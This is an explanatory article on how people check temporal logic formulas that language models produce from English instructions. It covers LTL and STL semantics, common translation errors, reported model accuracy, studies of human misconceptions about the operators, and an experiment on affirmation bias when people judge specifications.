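# Human review of machine-generated temporal logic formulas

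## What does a reviewer of a machine-generated formula have to check?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time. Engineers use it to specify properties that hardware or software must have, and roboticists use it to give robots tasks and safety rules. Writing the formulas takes training that most users lack, so researchers now use large language models to translate ordinary English into them. A person usually has to check the result before anyone relies on it, and what to check depends on what the formulas mean.

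### States, traces and operators

A temporal logic treats each possible history of a system as an infinite sequence of states, called a trace. Atomic propositions are basic statements that are either true or false in each state. For a panel with a red and a green light, they could be r for "the red light is on" and g for "the green light is on". Because a trace is infinite, people draw it as a finite part followed by a loop, such as "off, on, then off forever".

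Most research on translation uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then):

- G r ("always"): the red light is on in every state.
- F r ("eventually"): the red light is on in at least one state, and the present state counts.
- X r ("next"): the red light is on in the next state.
- r U g ("until"): the green light comes on at some point, and the red light is on in every state before that.

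*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) defines these operators using T(k), the trace T without its first k states. T satisfies G φ if T(k) satisfies φ for every k ≥ 0, and F φ if T(k) satisfies φ for some k ≥ 0. T satisfies X φ if T(1) satisfies φ. T satisfies φ U ψ if, for some k, T(k) satisfies ψ and T(j) satisfies φ for every j < k.

A formula with no temporal operator constrains only the first state, so r is satisfied even if the red light is on at the start and never comes on again. The operator U requires its right-hand side to become true at some point, so a trace violates r U g if red stays on forever and green never comes on.

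Operators also nest. For example, G(request → F grant) requires that a grant eventually follow every request, and G F r requires the red light to be on infinitely often. A specification consists of one or more such formulas and divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies G, F and U to real-valued signals and attaches a time interval to each. In its standard form it has no X, because continuous time has no next moment. If d is a robot's distance from an explosive charge in metres, F[0,60](d > 100) requires d to exceed 100 at some moment in the next 60 seconds, and G[0,60](d > 100) requires it throughout that minute. A reviewer of an STL formula must therefore check its numbers as well as its structure. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translation into STL, lists physical units, numerical thresholds and time normalisation among the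 things most work on LTL never had to handle.

### From an English instruction to a moving robot

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". A correct translation is F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. A parser confirms that the model's output is a well-formed formula. A labelling function assigns to every state of the robot the propositions that are true there, so each drive produces a trace. Software then uses the formula and a model of the robot to compute a controller under which every drive satisfies the formula.

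Besides using the formula as a planning goal, a designer can use it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent then receives the reward when its trace satisfies the formula. The formula can also serve as a runtime rule in a monitor, a program that follows the robot's trace during the drive and stops the robot or raises an alarm once the trace has violated the formula.

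Suppose the model drops the G and produces F street_5 ∧ ¬parking_lot_2. The formula still parses, but the ban on parking lot 2 now covers only the first state. The planner may route the robot through the lot, and its guarantee still holds, since every route it plans satisfies the formula. A learning agent collects its full reward for the same route. The monitor finds the robot outside the lot in the first state and does not check the ban again. Every component has worked correctly, because the formula is what defines correct behaviour for each of them. Greenman and colleagues write that "there are no safeguards" when a user misunderstands a property.

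Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and all the machinery described above does this. Validation checks whether the specification expresses what the person wants. Only validation can catch the missing G, and it requires knowing the person's intention, which the formula does not contain.

Some automatic checks can catch a few more errors. A vacuity check flags a formula that holds only trivially, as G(request → F grant) does on a system where no request ever arrives. A consistency check looks for at least one trace that satisfies a whole set of formulas. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) added a consistency check to a translation tool for small language models and tried it on three requirements: "every request must be granted", "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made". The model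 translated the second as G ¬request, which means that no request is ever made. The checker reported a conflict with F request, which exposed the mistake.

This result is weak evidence that a consistency check catches mistranslations, because the three requirements contradict each other and the checker would have reported a clash after a perfect translation too. When the researchers changed the wording to "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removed the contradiction. The faulty parking lot formula would also pass a consistency check if checked alone, because many traces satisfy it.

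### One sentence, three formulas

A single sentence will serve as the running example: "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." It comes from the survey by Greenman and colleagues, where a student had proposed it as a question for other students. A correct formula is

(¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r).

The part in the right-hand brackets describes a state where red is on and is never on again afterwards. The part to the left of U requires red to be off in every earlier state. Together they require red to be on in exactly one state.

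Dropping the left-hand part and using F gives F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which requires only that there be a *last* red state. It puts no condition on the earlier states, so the light may already have been red many times. The formula looks like a shorter way to write the same thing, and some researchers who knew LTL gave it as their answer.

The other plausible mistake is G(r → X G ¬r), which means that whenever red is on, it is off at every later step. This rules out a second red state but does not require a first. A trace without red satisfies the formula, because an if-then statement is true wherever its if-part is false.

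| Trace | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | G(r → X G ¬r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off forever | allows | allows | allows |
| on, off, on, then off forever | forbids | allows | forbids |
| off forever | forbids | forbids | allows |
| on forever | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The correct formula allows exactly the traces that both wrong formulas allow, and each wrong formula also allows others. A reviewer who tests only examples of good behaviour will therefore get the expected answer every time and miss the fault. Comparing the formula symbol by symbol with a known correct one doesn't work either, since F r ∧ G(r → X G ¬r) is also correct but looks quite different.

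### What can be wrong with a formula

A missing G, as in the parking lot example, turns a rule about every state into a rule about only the first. Andresel and colleagues' tool made this mistake when it translated "p and q should not be both true" as ¬(p ∧ q).

Other errors concern *when* something must happen. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes an aerospace requirement that the output "will be set to" one of four computations in a certain navigation mode. The language model GPT-4o wrote G(valid_mode → output = …), which requires the output in the same state where the mode is valid. The reference formula puts an F before the output, because the system may need time to decide. English is often ambiguous about timing. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" can mean a grant in the same step, in the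 next step or at some later step.

In a formula with a deadline, the error can be a wrong number. LTL has no clock, so for a mine rover that places explosives, Schön and colleagues use propositions that become true when a deadline passes. G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone)) requires the rover to leave the blast zone before 60 seconds are up. If the formula used deadline_120 instead, which is also in the rover's vocabulary, it would have the right shape but give the rover twice as long to leave.

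Errors of scope attach a condition to the wrong part of the sentence. In another requirement from Ma and colleagues, an input angle is the weighted average of two modules' readings while both modules are in use, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". GPT-4o moved the exceptions into the if-part, producing G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average). The reference formula, G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))), requires the average until one of the exceptions occurs, even if dual mode ends first.

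The reference formula is also open to dispute, because the experts who write such formulas can make mistakes. This one uses U, which requires its right-hand side to happen eventually, so it forbids a flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns. Nothing in the English forbids such a flight.

A reversed implication is harder to spot. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a requirement that permits manual override except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini produced G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), which means that if automatic mode is selected and neither condition holds, override is permitted in the next state. This formula omits the requirement's only prohibition. Under EMCON the if-part is false, so a system that permits override during EMCON still satisfies the formula.

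A reviewer also has to check how the propositions are defined. Newcomb and Ochoa found models that packed several events into one proposition, or that defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions instead of using one and its negation. Both can then be true in the same state. A reviewer who reads only the operators will miss these problems.

Finally, a translation can match the wording of an instruction but not what its writer meant. In the test by Andresel and colleagues, "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" became F safe, which matches the sentence because it requires the system to reach a safe state at least once. The expected formula was G F safe, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. Comparing F safe with the sentence won't reveal the problem, because the two agree.

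Newcomb and Ochoa counted the errors in 450 generated formulas, roughly a quarter of which were wrong. A formula could have several errors. In 32 cases, part of the requirement was missing. In 29, the model had formulated a proposition badly, in 23, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement, and in 18, an expected temporal operator was missing. Only two errors were syntax errors, which a parser catches. Some of the others, such as the eight propositions phrased in the negative, are closer to bad style than to wrong meaning, so the count may overstate how many formulas would have made a verification tool give a wrong result.

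### Four tasks behind the word "checking"

Studies that report how well people check formulas have asked them to do quite different things.

One task is to decide whether a formula means the same as an English sentence. The reviewer has to understand the formula's operators and interpret the English. This comparison can expose translation errors but not a badly phrased instruction.

A narrower task is to decide whether one given trace satisfies a formula. Greenman and colleagues showed people four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever, and asked for a yes or no. A program can compute the correct answer, so the task measures whether the person knows the logic. A tool can also hide the formula, ask whether the behaviour is acceptable, and compare the reply with what the formula allows, in which case the reviewer doesn't need to know the logic. In both versions, the usefulness of the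 answer depends on the trace. "Off, on, then off forever" satisfies all three formulas of the running example, so judging it correctly does not help anyone tell them apart.

Language models give varying answers to the same request, so a tool can generate several formulas and let the user pick one. Newcomb and Ochoa doubt that this suits ordinary developers, who would need at least some familiarity with temporal logic to tell a correct formula from one that only looks correct. Software can help by finding a trace that satisfies one candidate but not another, as the method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does. But the user can pick a correct formula only if the tool has generated one. For the override requirement, four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested produced no correct formula in five attempts.

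The most demanding task is to decide whether *every* trace that the specification allows is acceptable. The reviewer judges the traces without reference to the English sentence, so this is the only task that covers faulty instructions as well as faulty translations. It is also validation in the literal sense. The specification usually allows infinitely many traces, and the reviewer has to think of the bad one. For example, someone reviewing G(r → X G ¬r) has to think of the trace in which the light never turns on, which nothing in the formula suggests.

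### How often are generated formulas wrong?

The newest figures come from Schön and colleagues, who tested two leading 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on three sets of robot instructions. They counted an output as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra (low reasoning effort) |
|---|---|---|
| 678 robot errands (visit places, move objects, take photos) | 91.0% | 88.5% |
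| 1,992 sentences for nested formulas about five colours | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

A reviewer of the stronger model's output would find about three wrong formulas in a hundred for the rover commands and about one in four for the nested sentences. The rover commands are easier because each combines up to three instances of eleven known patterns, and the prompt contained rules and examples. These results come from single runs, so small differences between the two models mean little.

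Many robots cannot call a model in a data centre. Schön and colleagues tried 20 ordinary models small enough to run on a laptop, and none scored above 57.5% on the errands, 38.0% on the nested sentences or 33.7% on the rover. Training for the specific task closes much of the gap. Schön and colleagues' own classifier, which assembles a formula from the answers to fixed questions, scored 95.4% on the rover but only 66.3% on the nested sentences.

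Such percentages may understate or overstate accuracy in real use. Scoring against a single reference counts other reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence as errors. Andresel and colleagues scored one set of translations of 36 difficult sentences, which experts had written for *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023). Accuracy was 50.0% when only the expert's reading counted and 63.9% when other plausible readings did too. However, a language model wrote the paraphrased rover commands, and people in a hurry probably write less tidy ones, which could make accuracy lower in real use.

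Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models on more realistic material, 15 requirements from real specification documents. They gave each requirement to each model five times and judged all 450 results by hand. On a single attempt, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%. Their paper appeared in August 2026, but the models are older than the ones in the table, and 15 requirements is a small sample.

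Older results are much worse and shouldn't be used to judge current systems. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, already an old model by then, got 49 of 112 aerospace requirements right without worked examples. It found 98.5% of the atomic propositions in the requirements, so most of its errors came from combining them. In 2023, Cosler and colleagues found that Codex, an early model for writing code, got 44.4% of their 36 expert sentences right. Accuracy has very likely risen a good deal since, but most of these papers used different sentences, so their results don't show an exact trend.

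*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on a related logic, which describes what agents can bring about by their choices. Given no worked examples, GPT-5.4 produced answers that a language model acting as judge marked correct 69.4% of the time, but only 21.3% of its answers matched the reference text exactly. If the judge was right, most of the correct formulas differed from the ones an expert had written, so a reviewer can't treat an unfamiliar form as a sign of error.

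A reviewer who concentrates on long formulas can miss errors in the translation of short, simple requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated the override requirement as medium in difficulty, but the six models got it right in only 17% of attempts. The models were right every time on a long requirement about repeated connection attempts with several stopping conditions, which had been rated as hard. They apparently succeeded because its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula step by step. They did worst on permissions, exceptions and differences between roles, which English can express in a dozen words.

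## Do people read temporal logic formulas correctly?

In the simplest kind of review, a person decides whether a formula matches the English instruction shown beside it. That only works if the person can read the formula, and even specialists sometimes can't. Greenman and colleagues began the research behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist's talk on planning with LTL. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it.

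### How well students and researchers did

Their survey ran in four rounds between 2020 and 2022. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another, because experts tend to overlook what beginners find hard. An online system called Quizius handed out the questions, favouring those that had already drawn differing answers, and collected almost 1,800 answers.

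Three later rounds reused the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings. The participants were 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students from the course a year after that. Most of the researchers (22 of 29) worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. The last 11 students talked through their reasoning, which helped to separate slips from misconceptions (settled wrong ideas about what an operator does).

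Participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging a trace | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 14% | 24% | 47% |

The percentages for traces come from counts of classified errors, 82 in 728 answers.

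Every group did better at reading formulas than at writing them, but part of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people can review formulas written by a language model. Software accepted only formulas exactly equivalent to the correct ones, while people judged the English answers, which can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who translates r U g as "red is on until green is on" gets full marks without showing that they know green must come on at some point. In 2021, 18 of the formulas marked wrong were correct under another reasonable reading of the English. Without them, the students' error rate for writing would be about 41%.

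The low error rates for traces need a similar correction. The trace questions were yes/no, so someone who knew nothing about LTL would get about half right by guessing.

### The main misconceptions

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into eleven categories. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. For each main misconception, there is a trace that someone who holds it will misjudge.

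| Misconception | Formula | Trace | Correct answer | Answer under the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G: a rule about the first state covers every state | r → X X X r | red off, on, then off forever | allows | forbids |
| Implicit F: r means that red comes on at some point | r | red off, then on forever | forbids | allows |
| Weak until: green may never come on | r U g | red on forever, green never on | forbids | allows |
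| Exclusive until: red must go off when green comes on | r U g | red alone, then red and green together forever | allows | forbids |
| Wrong state: the then-part applies one state later | G(r → g) | red alone, then green alone forever | forbids | allows |
| Eager F: F picks out the first red state | F G r | red on, off, then on forever | allows | forbids |

When people translated formulas into English, the most common error was the weak until, with 34 cases across the three rounds, followed by the wrong state (24), implicit G (22) and exclusive until (21). The paper's summary lists the wrong state as the most common error in this task, but its counts don't support that. One formula in the survey, (r U b) ∧ G r, reveals both misunderstandings of "until". It means that red is always on and blue comes on at least once. A reader who makes the weak until error will reduce it to "red is always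 on", and one who makes the exclusive until error will think it contradicts itself.

English probably encourages people to read "until" as exclusive, meaning that the first condition stops holding when the second becomes true. In their March 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues contrast two sentences about a robot. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" allows the robot to stay in the dock after charging. LTL's U never requires the left-hand side to become false, so a formula for the motor sentence needs an explicit ¬motor, as in motor U (¬motor ∧ destination).

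When people made implicit G errors, those writing formulas mostly left out a G that the sentence required, while those reading formulas mostly added a G that wasn't there. The formula r → X X X r applies only if red is on in the first state, but four researchers and four of the last 11 students read it as a rule about every state. Each researcher saw only three of the five reading questions, so the four are a larger share of those who saw this formula than of all the researchers.

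One wrong formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state" is F(r ∧ X G ¬r). It would be correct if F picked out the first red state, which is how people read it when they make the eager F mistake. Twelve students in 2021, three students in 2022 and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake. Greenman and colleagues suggest that designers of new logics could add an operator with the meaning these people expected.

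Replacing the symbols with English words doesn't solve the problem. The students in 2021 used Electrum, which writes X as "after". Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", using "after" to connect two events, as in English. But Electrum's "after" takes only one formula, so the language silently inserted an "and" in front of it. One student's answer became a formula that no trace can satisfy, yet it passed the syntax check. Electrum extends the modelling language Alloy. After the researchers reported the problem, the board that maintains Alloy agreed to restrict the automatic "and", and the course renamed the operator "next_state". An untrained reviewer is more likely than a logician to make this kind of error, because words like "after" and "until" seem self-explanatory.

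### Beginners, experts and traces that end

Many of the people who will review generated formulas know less LTL than students on a logic course. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence about such reviewers. It reports five more surveys with over 3,000 answers, including two surveys from a US course on embedded systems. Students in that course answered one set of questions after reading the textbook on their own and a longer, harder set after one lecture.

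The other three surveys concerned LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end. The participants were two classes at a UK university, attendees of a research symposium on LTLf, and possibly some of the attendees' colleagues. The UK students had already done an LTL exercise, on which the 2023 class got 92% of the answers right.

| Group | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
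| 31 students, textbook only (LTL) | 27% wrong | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students, after one lecture (LTL) | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students, 2023 (LTLf) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 (LTLf) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents (LTLf) | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between the beginners and everyone else is too large to dismiss. The beginners were students who had read a textbook chapter. They misdescribed almost half of the formulas, and they saw only two, neither containing U. A reviewer who has never studied logic would presumably do no better.

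The experts from the symposium misdescribed one formula in five, slightly more than the UK students did. Time pressure may explain some of this, because they had 15 minutes during the event and only ten of them finished in time.

The surveys also added to the catalogue some beginners' belief that X applies to all the states up to the one it refers to. These beginners would reject the trace "off, off, on, then off forever" for X X r, which constrains only the third state. This belief led to eleven answers that gave G ¬X X X r as the translation of "red cannot stay on for three states in a row". That formula bans red from the fourth state onwards and puts no limit on the first three.

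Two students wrote (G g) U (G ¬g) for a green light that is on for a while and then stays off. They seem to have thought that the left-hand G covers only the states before the change, but G always covers the whole rest of the trace, so the formula forbids the behaviour they wanted. A rarer mistake was to write G(b ∧ X ¬b) for a blue light that alternates between on and off. The G requires b ∧ X ¬b in every state, so the blue light would have to be both on and off in the second state.

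Finite traces add another difficulty, because the same formula can mean something different on them than on infinite traces. For example, G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) says that on an infinite trace, once red comes on, it alternates between off and on forever. On a finite trace, the formula forbids red altogether, because each red state requires another one two steps later and the trace must end. Seven answers missed this. One of them said that the trace must have at least three states, but no finite length is enough to allow red. A reviewer therefore has to know which of the two logics the tool uses, which the formula doesn't show.

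### Why a good reader can still miss an error

None of these surveys gave people a formula together with an English sentence and asked whether the two matched. A reviewer starts with the sentence, which may influence how they read the formula. Suppose the instruction is "whenever red is on, it is on again three states later" and the model produces r → X X X r, leaving out the G. A reviewer who habitually adds a G will read the formula as a correct translation. Models do leave out operators, as Newcomb and Ochoa's error counts show, so reviewers are likely to see formulas whose faults match their own misconceptions.

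In a related mistake, eight answers described G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)) as meaning that red blinks forever, but a trace in which red never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, where people think of one behaviour that fits and stop looking. They suggest that asking for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented the mistake. The same kind of trace makes G(r → X G ¬r) wrong for "exactly one state", since red never coming on satisfies that formula too.

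Errors also accumulate over a specification. If a reader misreads 15% of formulas, as the researchers did in 2021, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading five formulas correctly is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. At the students' 2022 error rate of 24%, it is about 25%. Real errors aren't independent, because someone who mistakes U for weak until will misread most formulas containing U and may read all the others correctly. But the survey formulas were also short and described three lights or three parts of a locomotive, and formulas for real systems are usually longer.

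People who can read single formulas may still misjudge what a whole specification guarantees. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people given this task averaged 45% accuracy.

### Errors with "if", "and" and "all"

Some misreadings have nothing to do with time. Among the US beginners in the 2024 study, the most common category of error was implicit G, with 68 cases, and the second was misuse of an ordinary connective or a proposition, with 57. A typical example of the second is taking "if x then y" to mean that x and y both hold.

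Psychologists had found systematic errors of this kind in everyday reasoning long before anyone surveyed users of LTL. In the 1990s a project at the University of Hertfordshire tested whether people make the same errors with Z, a software specification notation based on set theory and predicate logic. *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) reported the first experiment. In *Formal methods*, Loomes and Vinter (1996) argued from preliminary experiments that people make similar errors with formal descriptions as with English ones. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) described a further study, on statements about "all" and "some", whose participants were computing scientists trained in both logical deduction and Z.

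Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) returned to the question almost two decades later in *Formal Specification Comprehension* and again included implication in their tests. They argue that one of the main reasons formal methods remain hard to use is that specifications are hard to understand.

This older work is relevant to generated formulas because nearly every conditional requirement in LTL contains an implication. It can't show how people read G or U, because Z doesn't have them, and drawing a conclusion from a statement is a different task from comparing it with an instruction. Still, if people trained in logic misjudge implications, a reviewer without training has little protection against one that is reversed or that holds only because its if-part is false.

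### Would a simpler notation help?

One alternative to raw LTL is a library of property specification patterns, which are named templates for common requirements. In the "response" pattern, for example, a person fills in two events to state that the second follows whenever the first occurs. The corresponding formula is G(p → F s), but the person never has to see it.

*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) compared patterns with LTL and with a language for monitoring streams of events. The 215 participants expressed compliance rules in these notations. Their answers were more correct overall in patterns, although more advanced users seemed to cope equally well with patterns and the event language. A likely reason for the overall result is that templates already contain the operators people forget, such as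 G.

Czepa and colleagues, however, measured how well people write specifications, while a reviewer needs to read them. Another experiment, *How Understandable Are Pattern-based Behavioral Constraints for Novice Software Designers?*, compared graphical and textual patterns with 116 participants. It had no LTL condition, so it can't show whether novices understand a pattern better than the equivalent formula. Patterns also help only if the requirement fits one of the templates.

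### Can practice correct the misconceptions?

Another approach is to train the reader. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website with exercises based on the catalogue of misconceptions. Learners choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide which traces satisfy a formula. The tutor is meant for people who know some basic logic and have perhaps had a lecture or two on LTL.

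Each exercise starts with a randomly generated formula of up to four propositions, which is the correct answer. For example, the formula might be G(e → F h), which means that whenever a locomotive's engine is on, its headlight is on then or later. The tutor also needs plausible wrong answers. Swapping symbols at random might produce G(e ∧ F h), but few learners would choose it because the English sentence contains no "and", and a teacher would learn little from those who did.

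The tutor instead creates wrong answers by changing the correct formula to match known misconceptions, so each wrong answer suggests why a learner chose it. Prasad and colleagues call this method semantic mutation in their 2026 talk. Removing the G from G(e → F h) gives e → F h, which matches the implicit G misconception. Removing the F gives G(e → h), which matches the implicit F. Changing G to F gives F(e → F h), for someone who confuses "always" with "eventually". A formula of the form x U (¬x ∧ y) becomes x U y, which a learner with the exclusive until misconception will think means the same.

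After a mistake, the tutor shows a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. If the learner chose e → F h, for example, the engine might be off at first and come on later, while the headlight stays off forever. This trace violates the correct formula but satisfies e → F h, because e is false in the first state. In exercises on traces, learners can also step through the trace and see which parts of the formula hold in each state.

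The tutor gives each mistake a score that shrinks over time, and adds up the scores for each misconception. It then generates more formulas with the operators that the learner seems to misunderstand. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor displays a short text that describes the most likely misconception, explains the correct meaning and gives an example.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. Implicit G accounted for 29% of the errors. These figures come from volunteers and students who chose answers from a list, so they aren't comparable with the survey results, where people wrote their own answers. Some of the tutor's English is also hard to follow. For example, it translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", so a learner who gets that question wrong may still understand LTL.

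The tutor's data also can't show whether its users have overcome the weak until misconception, which nine of the 11 students in 2022 had. The paper's rule for this misconception turns x U y into (x U y) ∧ F y, but the two formulas are equivalent because U already requires y to happen, so the rule can't produce a wrong answer.

It is harder to establish whether the tutor improves anyone's understanding, and the 2025 paper reports no measure of improvement. Users answered about nine questions each on average, which at a 23% error rate means roughly two mistakes, so many of them probably left before they saw any text about a misconception. Simply comparing early and late answers would also be misleading, because the tutor is designed to give people more of what they find difficult. In their talk, Prasad and colleagues address this with a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct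 answer to the number of questions answered, adjusting for the individual learner and the difficulty of the formula. If that chance rose with the number of questions answered, it would be evidence that people get better at the tutor's exercises. It would not separate the tutor's effect from that of the course many of them were taking, or show that they catch more errors in generated formulas.

The tutor also doesn't ask students to explain a formula in English, the exercise that most resembles a reviewer's first step. Prasad and colleagues didn't want to rely on a language model to mark the answers, and they gave the exercise a lower priority because people had done well at it in 2022. But those people had taken a logic course or worked with LTL in their research. The beginners in the 2024 study got 39% to 48% of these questions wrong, and most reviewers of generated formulas will probably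 be more like the beginners.

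## Can people tell whether a specification guarantees the outcome they want?

Someone who reads every formula correctly may still approve a bad specification, because they must also judge all the behaviour it allows. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested people on this task in 2023 and again in 2024.

### An untested claim

Siu and colleagues wanted to check the common claim that temporal logic makes robots and learning agents interpretable. Each part of an STL formula refers to something definite, such as a speed or a deadline, whereas the many values in a neural network have no individual meaning. The researchers searched Web of Science for work on temporal logic that used the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". They found 38 publications from 2012 to 2022, of which 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three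 of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none of the three used the cited findings in its algorithm. None of the 25 involved anyone other than its authors in interpreting the specifications it produced.

A search of one database with one query will miss papers, and Siu and colleagues did the scoring themselves. But even if they overlooked a few experiments, papers made the claim much more often than they tested it.

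They quote one formula from this literature that software had learned from data. It contains the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69). A reader can easily work out what the condition means and still not know whether a system that obeys it will behave well. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers had confused having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

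The 2023 experiment had 62 adult participants. Many were volunteers from the general public, and others came from formal methods research groups that the researchers had emailed. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers lowered some people's self-ratings after reading their explanations, because a few thought that everyday arithmetic was a form of formal logic.

Participants first learned STL notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game played on a grid, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved.

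Participants judged whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They earned $5 for taking part and $0.67 for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

A made-up specification shows why the task is difficult:

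F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,30] home ∧ G[0,30] ¬near_red

The specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps, be home at some point within 30 and keep away from red throughout. If blue fetches the flag and returns home in time, it satisfies the specification and wins. But if blue starts at home, F[0,30] home is already true at step 0, so blue can also satisfy the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, which doesn't win. F[0,20](flag ∧ F[0,10] home) would require blue to be home after reaching the flag.

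### What does a score of 45% mean?

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored about 33%. A mixture of guessing and a preference for "valid" could therefore produce the 45% average, so the average alone doesn't show that participants understood the specifications at all.

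The score is probably too harsh in one respect, because it seems to count an answer as wrong if the participant rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason. A reviewer might wrongly believe that no plan can satisfy a specification, when some plan satisfies it and loses, but would still send the specification back for correction.

Siu and colleagues looked for factors that predicted correct answers. Familiarity with formal methods did so only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28 with the score. Education was a significant predictor in the main analysis but not in a separate test. Age and the length and nesting of the specification had no significant effect, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications.

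The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment can't show much about the effect of length. They were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", Siu told MIT News.

### Why people approved specifications that allowed a loss

Participants' accuracy also differed significantly depending on whether the specification was valid. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 in either direction large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

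They suggest several causes. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones and tend to avoid mental effort. Participants may also have been "satisficing", or settling for the first winning plan they found. With the made-up specification above, most people would probably think first of the plan that brings the flag home, because the specification seems to describe it.

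But the same pattern could arise without any preference for "valid". One losing plan is enough to prove a specification invalid, while proving it valid takes an argument that covers every plan. A conscientious participant who searches for a losing plan and doesn't find one will also answer "valid". The experiment can't distinguish people who never looked from people who looked and failed. A prompt such as "How could blue lose while obeying these rules?" might be enough for the first group, but the second would need software to find the losing plan.

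Some evidence of affirmation bias comes from outside this experiment. Siu and colleagues cite a similar bias in Vinter's work on Z. They also reanalysed the LTL survey by Greenman and colleagues, separating the traces that satisfied a formula from those that violated it. Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every case except the violating traces in the final round. That round had only 11 students, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance, and the LTL data therefore add little evidence of the bias.

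Half of the specifications in the 2023 experiment were faulty, and participants had no experience with the game that would help them guess how often a specification would be good. A reviewer who has seen a translation tool get nine formulas in ten right will expect most of its formulas to be right. That may well make them more likely to approve a faulty one, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Experts were just as confident when they were wrong

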